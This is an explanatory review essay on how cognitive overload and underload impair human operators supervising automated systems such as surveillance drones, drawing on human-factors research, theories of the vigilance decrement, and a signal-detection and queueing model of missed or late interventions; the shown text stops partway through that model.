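# Cognitive overload and cognitive underload in human supervision of automated systems

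## What a supervisor has to do, and two ways to fail at it

In human supervision of an automated system, a machine does a task while a person watches, ready to step in. Airline pilots, control-room staff and drivers of partly self-driving cars all spend some of their time doing this. The person can fail because the system produces more than anyone could take in, or because it leaves them so little to do that their attention drifts. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call these conditions cognitive overload and cognitive underload. They matter most where a missed event affects someone's life, safety or privacy.

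*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2020), by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, presents two cases, robotic surgery and surveillance drones. The drones fly and search an area without help, looking for anyone who behaves suspiciously or fits a description. They profile that person by classifying appearance and movement, and issue a warning if necessary. A human operator monitors the information they send back and their intended next actions, and must intervene when a drone is about to profile or warn someone, because both call for a moral decision. Profiling invades a stranger's privacy, but holding back may put other people in danger. The stakes range from an unnecessary recording or a theft from a shop to force against an innocent person or a terrorist attack that nobody stopped.

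### The terms

A supervisor watches an automated system do a task and may intervene, but does not do the task. A morally sensitive event is a moment at which what the system does next affects human values enough to need a moral decision. Van der Waa and colleagues set the threshold at the point where the moral side of the situation is important enough to warrant more involved deliberation than routine choices get. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, use a broader definition that counts as moral any decision that affects human values, including a decision to hold back or to leave the matter to someone else. Under that definition, a drone would raise a moral question almost every time it turned its camera over a street.

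Moral supervision is watching a system's work in order to recognise morally sensitive events. Van der Waa and colleagues use the psychologist Robert Sternberg's model of ethical reasoning to break it down into recognising a situation that needs a response, identifying its moral dimensions, and judging whether they are significant. The drone operator does this on top of ordinary supervision (tracking where the drones are, what they have found and what they will do next). Both kinds of supervision depend on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

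Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity to process information. This is a working definition. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 publications, found no universally accepted definition, and proposed a new one. The international standard, ISO 10075, uses "mental workload" only as an umbrella term. According to *Evaluating mental workload* (Bartolomei, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026), the standard distinguishes mental stress, meaning all the external influences that affect a person mentally, from mental strain, their immediate effect within the person, which varies with skill, age and present condition. The same set of drone feeds can therefore overload a novice but leave an experienced operator with little to think about.

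Cognitive overload occurs when a task requires more processing than the supervisor can do in the time available, while cognitive underload occurs when it requires too little active engagement to hold the supervisor's attention. Both are mismatches between a task and a person, so neither can be identified from the task alone. *Examining the Mental Workload Associated With Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, the plan for a systematic review, similarly describes overload as demands too high for limited resources and underload as demands too low for sufficient resources, with poorer performance in both cases. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Mental Versus Physical Workload* adds that either mismatch can be quantitative or qualitative. For a drone operator, too many feeds would be a quantitative overload, and a single feed that is too hard to interpret would be a qualitative one. Underload has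 the same two forms, so an operator watching twenty screens may still be underloaded if nothing on them requires thought.

### States that are easy to confuse with these two

Writers on dull supervisory work often don't distinguish underload from boredom and fatigue. ISO 10075, as summarized by Bartolomei and colleagues, separates several conditions. Mental fatigue is a temporary loss of mental and physical efficiency that is relieved by rest. Monotony is drowsiness and sluggish response that develop gradually during long, uniform tasks. Reduced vigilance is a state of lower activation in which people detect less during surveillance or inspection work with little variety. Mental satiation is an irritable rejection of repetitive work, with a feeling of getting nowhere and often with raised activation. A change of task or surroundings can relieve the last three even without rest.

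Underload may cause these conditions, but it should not share a name with them. An operator who has been busy monitoring several feeds for ten hours is fatigued but was never underloaded. Boredom, in the everyday sense, seems to cover both monotony and satiation. One bored operator nods off, while another fidgets and looks for something else to do. Both may miss the same event, but caffeine would help only the sleepy operator.

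Complacency differs from underload even more. It means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention. Treating it as a form of underload would therefore mean looking for its cause in quiet shifts instead of the busy conditions where the experiments found it.

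Overload depends on the ratio between the processing a task demands and the time it allows. Time pressure therefore makes overload more likely, but it is not the same thing. An operator with one drone, one attacker on the screen and one obvious response has to act very fast but has little to process because the decision is simple, which makes overload less likely. An operator with a wall of feeds may be unable to keep up with them even when there is no urgent decision to make.

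### Four steps, and where each failure strikes

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a military version of the drone case that shows the parts of the job clearly. A drone is surveying an area at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes, when civilians unexpectedly come into view. The operator can keep the drone low to inspect the area thoroughly, or send it higher to protect the civilians' privacy.

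Before making that choice, the operator has to notice the people on the screen and then recognise that their presence has turned a routine flight into a moral matter. The operator then has to decide whether to change course and, if so, intervene. All four steps have to fit into the time window, which runs from the first sign of the event to the last moment when intervening still helps.

An operator may have little time to intervene. Suppose the civilians become visible forty seconds before the drone is close enough to film their faces. An operator who takes five seconds to notice them, five to recognise the moral issue, fifteen to decide and five to send the command finishes with ten seconds to spare. If the same operator is busy with another feed and takes twenty-five seconds to notice the civilians, the judgement may be just as good, but the command goes out ten seconds too late and their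 faces are filmed, as they would have been if the operator had never looked.

Overload can disrupt any of the steps. The operator may be looking at a different feed when the civilians appear, or may see figures but, having lost track of which drone this is and how low it is about to fly, fail to recognise the moral question. An operator who does reach the decision may have to make it with little understanding of the scene, and the command may then have to wait behind others.

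Underload mostly causes failures at the first step. A drowsy or distracted operator does not perceive the civilians, so the later steps never happen. An underloaded operator who does notice them has plenty of spare capacity for the decision, but is well placed to make it only if they have kept up with the mission. Someone who has half-watched for an hour may first have to work out what the drone was doing in order to understand what the civilians' presence means, and this uses up some of the limited time left to act.

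Moral supervision differs from other monitoring in the recognition step. In most laboratory studies of attention, the experimenter tells people in advance what a signal looks like, but morally sensitive events have no fixed appearance. Van Diggelen and colleagues stress that small changes in context can greatly affect the moral assessment of a military action, and they retell an American colonel's description of a situation in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, approach the building and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The gunfire is obvious, but the moral assessment depends on whether there are families, captives or people sheltering from the war inside, which the soldiers cannot see. Findings about how people detect lights, tones or warning messages should therefore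 apply fairly well to perceiving an event and acting on it in time, but much less to recognizing what is morally at stake.

### The claim, and what supports it

Van der Waa and colleagues make their claim about one division of labour, which they call the "human moral decision maker" design. Machines do all the work that is not morally sensitive. The human supervises the work's progress and moral sensitivity, and takes over whenever a moral decision comes up. This works only if the human can foresee morally sensitive decisions in time and understand their implications, and the machine can halt and resume at any moment.

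The design, they argue, relies heavily on the human having a suitable workload. An overloaded human might make worse moral decisions because they lack important situation awareness. An underloaded human might become distracted or drowsy and miss moral decisions, which the machine then makes implicitly. They argue that surveillance operators will lose the understanding they need as the number of drones goes up, and that decisions to profile or warn may then come too often or too seldom.

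The half of the claim about overload concerns the quality of decisions, while the half about underload concerns decisions that are never made. The paper's summary of the design's drawbacks makes the broader claim that under- or overload may keep the human from perceiving morally sensitive decisions or from making them in time. The broader version seems better, because an operator with too many feeds can miss a group of civilians as completely as a sleepy one can. In both cases the machine's default applies, and the drone flies on at the altitude in its plan.

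The drone scenario also implies a practical tension, because the morally sensitive decisions in it are the less frequent ones. An operator with a single drone could wait a long time for anything to decide, and the obvious remedy, giving that operator more drones, leads to the overload the paper warns about. It is an empirical question whether there is a comfortable number in between, and whether that number stays the same when a quiet afternoon turns into a riot.

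Van der Waa and colleagues give a plausible argument for how overload and underload could arise, but they do not try to settle whether they do. They say that both effects "might" happen, cite no experiment for them at that point, and give no figure for how many drones or how long a watch would be too much. They leave evaluation of their designs to future research. They are also unsure where the load comes from. When they discuss a design that frees the human from supervising the work itself, they allow that moral supervision alone may be as taxing as the two kinds of supervision combined.

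### Why it matters for meaningful human control

The argument bears on "meaningful human control", a requirement that has become central to the debate over autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. They found no agreed definition and worried that the phrase might become a pleasant-sounding slogan. They propose three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control. Article 36 had also put adequate information first in its list, according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*.

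Being at the console is not enough to meet such a standard. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow Horowitz and Scharre's example of an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. That operator is "in the loop" and affects what happens, but lacks the information or the options to direct it. They add that someone may also lack the psychological capacity to respond appropriately. Overload and underload are two ordinary ways of lacking that capacity, and they can affect even a competent and conscientious person.

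Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that a system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. In the drone case, the system is supposed to respond to reasons such as the civilians' privacy through the operator. If the operator never notices the civilians, tracking fails unless somebody has built that reason into the system beforehand. Tracing may still appear to be satisfied, since an operator was on duty. Van der Waa and colleagues list it as an advantage of their design that the human is responsible for moral decisions made *or missed*, though they also warn that the human may become an "ethical scapegoat"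 if people apply the design wrongly.

Van Diggelen and colleagues take the stricter view that human control is meaningful only when the human has enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. They argue that a design that gives a person a moral task without those conditions makes the task impossible. In their example, a car abruptly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic, and they say the driver was never in control.

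"Enough time" can be short. Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and who relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, still has meaningful control. This case suggests that the time a person needs depends on how much they already understand when they must decide. It may also depend on how much people have decided in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as when an operator rules out low flight over civilians before a drone takes off. Prior control gives people more time to deliberate, but they know less about the situation that will arise.

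Staying aware of what an automated system is doing also takes work. When van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers through a virtual-reality mission with robot teammates, participants said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. Some also said that control should not mean a higher workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's actions. These are remarks by eight people about an early design, and they do not show how well anyone performed. Still, the soldiers wanted more information about the robots and less work in supervising them, and a designer who adds information carelessly will probably add work as well.

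## Theories of why both extremes impair attention

It is harder to explain why supervisors miss things when they have too little to do than when they have too much to watch. A drone operator with a single quiet feed has nothing competing for their attention, so they should be in the best position to notice civilians walking into view. A theory that covers both extremes has to explain why this operator may do no better than a colleague watching many screens.

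### One curve for both extremes

The oldest explanation, which textbooks call the Yerkes-Dodson law, is that performance follows an upside-down U: it improves as arousal (a person's general level of activation) rises to some middle level, then worsens as arousal rises further. On this view, a drowsy operator has too little arousal and a panicking one has too much, and a well-designed job keeps people near the middle.

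The experiment behind the Yerkes-Dodson law, reported in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908), tested how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed at which "dancing mice" learn. According to Simply Psychology's *Yerkes-Dodson Law of Arousal and Performance*, each mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one, and received a mild electric shock if it entered the white one. It had learned the task once it chose correctly ten times out of ten on three days in a row. In the first series, mice needed many tries when the shock was very weak and fewer as it got stronger, until the strongest shock slowed them down again. The curve therefore relates shock strength to learning, and applying it to a bored operator's ability to notice things takes several further steps that the experiment doesn't support.

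Teigen (2017), in *En artikkel for alle arstider*, recalls writing a critique of the law in 1994 because introductory textbooks presented the 1908 work as a finding about arousal, or sometimes stress, and performance. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, similarly call the original "more cited than read". They add that the idea of arousal as a single quantity has failed. This objection is more serious than the historical one, because without a single quantity the curve has no horizontal axis on which to place the operator. Placement is already difficult in the irritable state of mental satiation, when an operator with far too little to do may be highly aroused.

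The curve does have some support from modern neuroscience. In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) describe the locus coeruleus, a brainstem structure that supplies almost all of the neocortex's norepinephrine. This chemical regulates how neurons respond to incoming information. When the locus coeruleus has a moderate baseline firing rate, its brief responses to relevant stimuli stand out and the person can concentrate on the task. When the baseline rate is too high or too low, relevant stimuli no longer stand out from irrelevant ones and the person becomes easily distracted.

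This is a better candidate for a mechanism than anything in the mouse experiment, but it is unclear how it relates to arousal. Chong and Baldwin cite experiments in which small pupils, taken as a sign of low baseline firing, accompanied low arousal and poor performance. Elsewhere in the same paper, they associate low arousal with *high* baseline firing. Unless they use "arousal" in two senses, it is hard to tell which side of the curve a bored supervisor is on.

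### Attention as a limited supply

Limited-resource theory explains poor performance by limited capacity instead of arousal. People can process only so much at once, and they perform badly when their tasks together require more. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) traces one version of the theory to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who proposed a single pool of capacity. Christopher Wickens later divided the pool along four dimensions, including the sense a task uses and the stage of processing it involves. Tasks that draw on the same part of the pool interfere with each other most. A drone operator should therefore find it easier to watch one feed and listen to a radio report than to watch two feeds.

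Resource theory explains overload well, but it seems to predict that an operator watching one quiet feed, with capacity to spare, should miss nothing. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* argues that a shortage of resources does not explain why people's minds wander during undemanding monitoring. The paper also criticises "resources" as a general-purpose metaphor that mixes cognitive processes, such as memory, with energetic ones, such as effort.

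Defenders of resource theory can respond that quiet watching uses more resources than it seems to, which is the overload side of the dispute over the vigilance decrement. They can also argue that the total supply of resources changes.

### A supply that shrinks

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, argue that underload can be at least as harmful as overload and that few people had tried to explain why. Their malleable attentional resources theory holds that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. Under this theory, when an operator's drones need no help, the operator's capacity shrinks to roughly what monitoring them requires, leaving the operator without a full reserve of attention for an emergency.

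If the civilians then appear, the demand on the operator jumps. If capacity recovers more slowly than demand rises, the operator falls short on a task they could have managed an hour earlier. The theory therefore explains the harm of underload as a brief overload, in which the event requires more attention than the operator has available at that moment. How much this matters depends on how quickly capacity recovers. A two-second recovery hardly matters in a forty-second time window, but it could matter a great deal to a driver.

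In *Malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton (2002) tested the theory in a driving simulator. They compared four levels of car automation, measuring drivers' mental workload with a secondary task and recording their eye movements. Some levels of automation clearly reduced workload, and Young and Stanton concluded from the eye movements that attentional capacity rose and fell with workload. They considered the theory fully supported by the data.

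The weak point is inferring capacity from eye movements, which show where people look and for how long. A driver who looks at something for longer without getting more done may have less capacity, or may be making less effort because nothing is urgent. A driver making less effort could presumably speed up as soon as something happened, whereas one with reduced capacity could not. The same ambiguity affects *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a study of brain potentials that reports the finding in its title. The study does suggest that attention can decline without a long, monotonous watch, which fits Young and Stanton's theory better than one in which boredom has to build up.

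### Adapting to stress

Hancock and Ganey wanted to replace the inverted U with the "extended U", which Peter Hancock and Joel Warm had proposed in 1989 and which uses attention and adaptability instead of arousal. The curve has a broad, flat top because people can compensate over a wide range of demands, for example by concentrating harder or changing their strategy, so their performance stays about the same. Performance drops near the extremes, where they can no longer adapt. The model treats too little stimulation as a source of stress, like too much, because people have to adapt to both.

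The two curves predict different patterns of supervisor performance. If the inverted U is right, any move away from the optimal workload reduces performance, so a slightly dull shift should produce slightly more missed events. If the extended U is right, the operator can maintain performance for some time by working harder, but it then falls quickly, and an employer who only counted missed events would get little warning. The flat top of the extended U also implies that there is a range of acceptable numbers of drones per operator, with performance dropping sharply on either side of it.

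The model's flexibility is also a drawback, because it allows researchers to explain good performance as successful adaptation and poor performance as failed adaptation. To test the model, they need a way to tell that an operator is near the limit of their ability to adapt before performance drops, such as a measure of strain.

### Three measures of load

Mark Neerincx, a designer of ships' control rooms at the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the demands of a task rather than the operator's inner state in *Cognitive task load analysis* (2003). He measures the percentage of time the task occupies, the level of information processing, and the number of switches between sets of tasks.

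Mioch (2010) expresses the time measure as the time that tasks require divided by the time available. By a common rule of thumb, people become overloaded when this ratio is somewhere above 70 to 80 per cent. An operator with nine minutes of work to do in ten minutes is past that limit even if each task is simple.

Neerincx classifies the level of processing with a scheme from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skilled actions run almost automatically. Rule-based actions follow a known procedure ("if this alarm sounds, close that valve"). Knowledge-based work requires the person to analyse a new situation and plan a response, which can put a heavy load on working memory. Switching between tasks adds to the load, because an operator who turns from a stopped engine to a fire on deck has to bring to mind a different goal, different knowledge and a different part of the ship.

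Neerincx identifies four combinations that cause trouble:

| Problem | Time occupied | Level of processing | Task switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Low | Low | Low |
| Vigilance | High | Low | Low |
| Cognitive lock-up | High | Any | High |
| Overload | High | High | High |

Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to stick with one task even when another has become more urgent. An operator absorbed in following a suspect on one feed might see a warning on another and still not turn to it.

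The distinction between underload and vigilance is the most useful one here. An operator who may look away until an alert sounds is occupied for little of the time, while one who must keep watching a quiet feed is occupied all the time despite doing hardly anything. By the time ratio alone, the second operator would be at 100 per cent and count as severely overloaded, so a measure of load must also include the level of processing. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a design in which the human has to spot moral decisions as they come up, which seems to place the operator under "vigilance" for much of a quiet shift.

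Duration matters too. In Neerincx's scheme, neither underload nor continuous watching is a problem for periods under five minutes, but performance in continuous monitoring may start to decline after about ten. Momentary overload can occur at any point. A moral event could also quickly move an operator from one load state in the table to another. Deciding whether to send a drone higher for the sake of a group of strangers looks like knowledge-based work, and the operator would have to do it in the middle of a task that had required almost no thought.

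Neerincx reports that in a realistic simulator of a Dutch frigate's control centre, performance fell substantially in the model's problem regions. He leaves their exact boundaries to research in each field of work. A designer can therefore use the model to decide what to measure in a drone control room, but not to predict how many feeds would cause problems.

### The dispute over the vigilance decrement

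People who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, and most of the decline usually comes early. Researchers have long disagreed about the cause of this vigilance decrement. The disagreement matters in practice because those who think watching is too demanding will want to lighten the job, while those who think it is too dull will want to give the watcher more to do.

According to the overload account, watching drains resources because the operator must continuously decide whether what is on the screen is a signal, which uses up capacity faster than they can restore it. Guidetti and colleagues favour this account and propose a physical basis for it. When the blood cannot supply enough energy, neurons draw on glycogen, a stored sugar, in neighbouring cells called astrocytes, and a long watch runs the store down. They cite studies in which blood flow in the brain slowed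 as detection got worse, and others in which the decrement grew when non-signals arrived more often.

The physical version has met strong objections. Pattyn, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice*, call it a serious scientific mistake to treat feeling out of energy as evidence of an actual loss of energy. They note that in experiments on self-control, people recovered from apparent depletion after rinsing their mouths with a sweet drink, which suggests that the drink acted as a reward rather than as fuel. Chong and Baldwin point out that the brain's energy use changes little between work and rest, and that a task changes local blood flow by 5 per cent at most. They suggest that prolonged activity instead builds up a load on the connections between neurons, which sleep then regulates. This evidence counts against the idea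 that the watcher runs out of sugar, but it leaves open whether watching is demanding in some other way.

In the underload account, the watcher gets bored because little happens, and attention drifts. Mindlessness theory proposes that the watcher gradually starts responding automatically, while mind-wandering theory proposes that attention moves to other things, such as plans for the evening. As evidence, Pattyn and colleagues cite the link between off-task thoughts and lapses of attention, and signs of bodily relaxation as performance declines. Off-task thoughts also become more frequent as a watch goes on. This is hard to explain with a simple depletion theory, since a watcher who was running out of resources should have fewer left for daydreaming.

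David Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the two accounts in their resource-control theory. They assume that the total supply of attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on a task requires executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking towards a goal. This control weakens with time, so a growing share of attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Performance suffers once too little attention is left for the task. An operator with an easy feed could daydream for a while without performing worse, whereas one with a difficult feed would start missing things sooner.

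This explains why people can find a watch tiring and still daydream more as it goes on. It is less clear why control should weaken if no resource runs out. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people settle into less effortful strategies as they learn how unlikely a signal is. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, find this explanation rather abstract. The evidence they review is also mixed. In one study, the decline in control correlated only weakly with the decline in detection, and another found no decline in control.

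Opportunity-cost models offer a possible explanation. As a task continues, people weigh the value of carrying on against the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it. If so, rewards should help, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that they do, though only for a short time. High stakes might help as well. They cite a mammography study in which readers did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time, and contrast it with laboratory tasks where a miss has almost no consequences. Moral stakes may not protect drone operators in the same way, because a drone operator may go an hour with nothing to judge, while someone reading mammograms must judge each image.

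### Tests that raise or lower the demand

Making a watch more or less demanding and measuring the change in the decrement could settle the dispute, but the many experiments that have done this conflict. According to the 2025 review by Hemmerich and colleagues, several studies found a steeper decline under higher demands, while another found worse performance in an easier task than in a dual task.

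Part of the trouble is that "demand" covers several things. Making signals fainter tends to steepen the decline, while making them more varied improves performance. Both changes make the task harder, but variety also makes it more interesting. Adding a memory requirement also has inconsistent effects. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people looked for a pair of digits with one slightly smaller than the other, while others had to remember the size of the previous pair and compare it with the new one. The decline was steeper in the group that only had to look, the opposite of what resource theory implies.

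Reviewers disagree about what the theories predict. Hemmerich and colleagues take underload theory to imply that attention drifts more when a task is easier. According to Guidetti and colleagues, underload theory allows the decrement to stay the same or increase as demands rise. If Guidetti and colleagues are right, a steeper decline in a harder task is compatible with both theories.

Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, varied the demand unusually cleanly by changing only the instructions. Everyone saw the same kinds of display, with rows of arrows, sometimes with the central arrow clearly out of line, and occasionally a red countdown. People with a single task responded only to the displaced arrow. Those with a dual task also had to stop the countdown, and those with a triple task had to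 do both and report which way the central arrow pointed on the ordinary trials.

The experimenters randomly assigned 120 people to the single or dual task and to real or sham brain stimulation, with 30 in each group. The real stimulation lasted about 28 minutes and passed a weak current through the scalp over the right posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in vigilance. For the triple task, they used data from 120 people in two earlier studies with the same stimulation.

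An earlier experiment by Luna and colleagues had found a decline with one task and with three, but not with two, which is consistent with an inverted U. Hemmerich and colleagues therefore preregistered the predictions that there would be no decline in the dual task and that stimulation would reduce the decline in the single task. Instead, detection declined in both tasks, at rates that did not differ reliably, and stimulation did not change either decline. In the triple task, detection declined more steeply under sham stimulation than it did in the easier tasks, and real stimulation reduced the decline to about the level seen in those tasks.

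The triple-task result favours the overload account, since more demand went with a steeper decline. However, the triple-task participants came from other studies and detected fewer signals from the start (82 per cent in the first block, against 94 and 96 per cent for the single and dual tasks). The single-task result weakens Luna and colleagues' experiment as evidence that moderate demand is best, because participants did no worse with one task than with two.

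The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of underload, so it does not show that underload is harmless. A displaced arrow appeared on a fifth of the trials, or roughly once every twenty seconds, whereas a drone operator might wait hours for a morally sensitive event. Even the easiest condition was therefore much busier than the shifts that worry van der Waa and colleagues.

### A quiet watch can be hard work

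People with the single task responded to only one trial in five, but they had to watch every trial, just as the other participants did. Much of the dispute over the decrement is about whether to judge a task's demands by how often people act or by how much they have to watch. Early underload theories assumed that an operator who presses a button twice in an hour has an undemanding job. They could not explain why people consistently describe vigilance tasks as effortful, tiring and stressful.

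Overload theorists take these reports as evidence that watching itself consumes resources. Underload theorists can also explain the effort. According to Guidetti and colleagues, mindlessness theory treats the return from a mindless state to a mindful one as effortful, so the operator gets tired from repeatedly dragging their attention back to a boring screen. A workload questionnaire cannot show which explanation is right, because it measures only how hard the hour felt.

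Clearer displays should help if a supervisor's effort goes into telling signals from non-signals, but they might make things worse if it goes into staying on the task at all, by leaving even less to think about. In either case, the number of things a supervisor does is a poor guide to how hard they are working. Underloaded supervisors can find a task laborious because it takes effort to keep their attention on something that doesn't engage them enough to hold it.

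Hancock goes further and suggests that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic" (caused by treatment), because experimenters produce it by forcing people to keep watch in artificial conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues reply in their review that similar declines occur in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. If Hancock is right, the decrement could still affect drone operators, who are also required to keep watch.

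Watching for moral events probably takes more effort than most laboratory vigilance tasks. In the same review, Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish *executive vigilance*, which requires deciding whether a critical signal is present (as in looking for the displaced arrow), from *arousal vigilance*, which only requires reacting quickly to something that always calls for a response (as in stopping the countdown). Moral supervision resembles the arrow task, but without a fixed rule for what counts as a critical signal. Each person who walks into view could be a passer-by or a reason to change the drone's course, and the operator has to judge which, even if the course almost never needs to change. This is an extrapolation, since the arrow experiment involved no moral judgements.

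### Active and passive fatigue

Overload and underload may both cause fatigue, but of different kinds. Pattyn and colleagues distinguish active fatigue, which comes from prolonged, continual adjustment to a task, from passive fatigue, which comes from long periods of monotony. Three hours of driving in city traffic causes active fatigue, while three hours of watching a car steer itself along an empty motorway causes passive fatigue. Passive fatigue is closer to what ISO 10075 calls monotony and reduced vigilance than to its "mental fatigue".

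Pattyn and colleagues think the distinction resolves the apparent contradiction between the two accounts of the decrement, because each describes a different cause of the same lapse. Chong and Baldwin apply a similar view to drivers who monitor automation. They cite a simulator study in which drivers' pupils shrank during the drive, their reactions tended to slow, and they reported more mind-wandering by the end. Chong and Baldwin interpret this as passive fatigue, in which the effort of staying vigilant comes to outweigh the benefits, arousal falls, and attention goes elsewhere.

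The distinction works well for the two drivers, but it is harder to apply to an operator who watches a quiet feed and strains to miss nothing. This operator makes no continual adjustments, so they do not have active fatigue by Pattyn and colleagues' definition. They could have it by Chong and Baldwin's broader definition, which is based on cognitive load and time on task. The operator may well have both kinds of fatigue at once, because concentrating is tiring and the feed provides little stimulation. A break would then help with the tiredness, but the task would still be dull afterwards.

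## A model of missed and late interventions

The theories of attention suggest that operators will have trouble at both extremes of load, but they do not predict how many events an operator will miss. A rough calculation can show how missed and late responses would combine. It uses signal detection theory to model whether the operator responds to an event, and queueing theory to model whether the response comes in time. The figures for the drone operator are invented, so only the way they change with load matters.

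### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the drones flag everything that might need attention, such as a pedestrian, a parked van or a small crowd, and the operator judges whether each event is morally sensitive. Signal detection theory assumes that every event gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is sensitive. Sensitive events give more evidence on average than routine ones, but the amount varies within each group, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The operator intervenes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

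Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations, so it measures how well the operator can tell sensitive events from routine ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. A common convention, which *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* also follows, measures it from the midpoint between the two means. If both curves have the same spread, then:

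hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate is the share of sensitive events in which the operator intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of routine events in which they do.

With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the operator intervenes in 84 per cent of sensitive events and 16 per cent of routine ones. If c rises to 1, hits fall to 50 per cent and false alarms to 2 per cent. The operator tells the events apart as well as before but needs more evidence before acting.

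If sensitivity falls instead, with d′ dropping from 2 to 1 while c stays at 0, hits fall to 69 per cent and false alarms rise to 31 per cent. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise vigilance researchers for relying mainly on the hit rate, which falls whether operators lose sensitivity or raise their criterion. False alarms can distinguish the two, but only if there are enough of them at the start, because a rate near zero has little room to fall. An employer reading the log of an operator who rarely intervenes has the same difficulty. A clearer display might help an operator who has lost sensitivity, while one who has raised the criterion may need different instructions.

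### Rare events and needless interventions

Suppose that 1 event in 200 is morally sensitive. At c = 0, the operator intervenes in about 32 of the 199 routine events and has an 84 per cent chance of intervening in the sensitive one. About 97 per cent of the interventions are therefore needless. An operator who keeps halting drones needlessly will be tempted to raise the criterion. At c = 1, the operator makes fewer than five needless interventions per 200 events but misses half of the sensitive events.

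Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that produces the best results on average:

c = [ln(routine events ÷ sensitive events) + ln Q] / d′

Q is the benefit of responding correctly rather than wrongly to a routine event, divided by the same benefit for a sensitive event. If both mistakes are equally bad, Q is 1 and the best criterion is ln(199)/2, or about 2.65. An operator who uses this criterion will be right as often as possible, but will ignore almost every event and catch only 5 per cent of the sensitive ones.

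Few people would accept that result for civilians in a drone's view, so missing a sensitive event and intervening needlessly cannot be equally bad. By the same formula, c = 0 is best if a miss is 199 times as bad as a needless intervention, and c = 1 is best if it is about 27 times as bad. Choosing a criterion therefore means deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other. If nobody does this beforehand, operators will do it at the console, probably without realising.

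A base rate of 1 in 200 is plausible. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets make up well below 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Rarity makes people miss a larger share of targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

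In such studies, hits and false alarms generally both fall, as they would with a higher criterion. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and they cannot weigh evidence they have not looked at. Higher stakes help only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Telling operators that civilians matter far more than a delayed flight may therefore not be enough to offset how rarely civilians appear.

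The base rate of morally sensitive events depends on how they are defined, whereas everyone can agree afterwards whether a suitcase contained a knife. If a broader definition made 1 event in 20 morally sensitive, 78 per cent of interventions at c = 0 would be needless instead of 97 per cent, even though the operator and the street were the same.

### The operator as a queue

An operator who would recognise an event may still reach it too late. The simplest queueing model has one server, here the operator, who handles events one at a time in order of arrival. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute. The operator can handle μ of them per minute on average, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most events take little time and a few take much longer. Utilisation, the share of time taken up by events that need attention, is λ/μ. The chance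 that an event takes longer than t minutes from arrival to completion, including any wait, is:

e^(−(μ−λ)t)

Suppose each drone raises six events an hour, each event takes the operator one minute on average, and the time window is three minutes. With eight drones, λ is 0.8 per minute and μ is 1 per minute, so the operator handles e^(−0.6), or 55 per cent, of events late. The figure is 17 per cent with four drones and 7 per cent with one.

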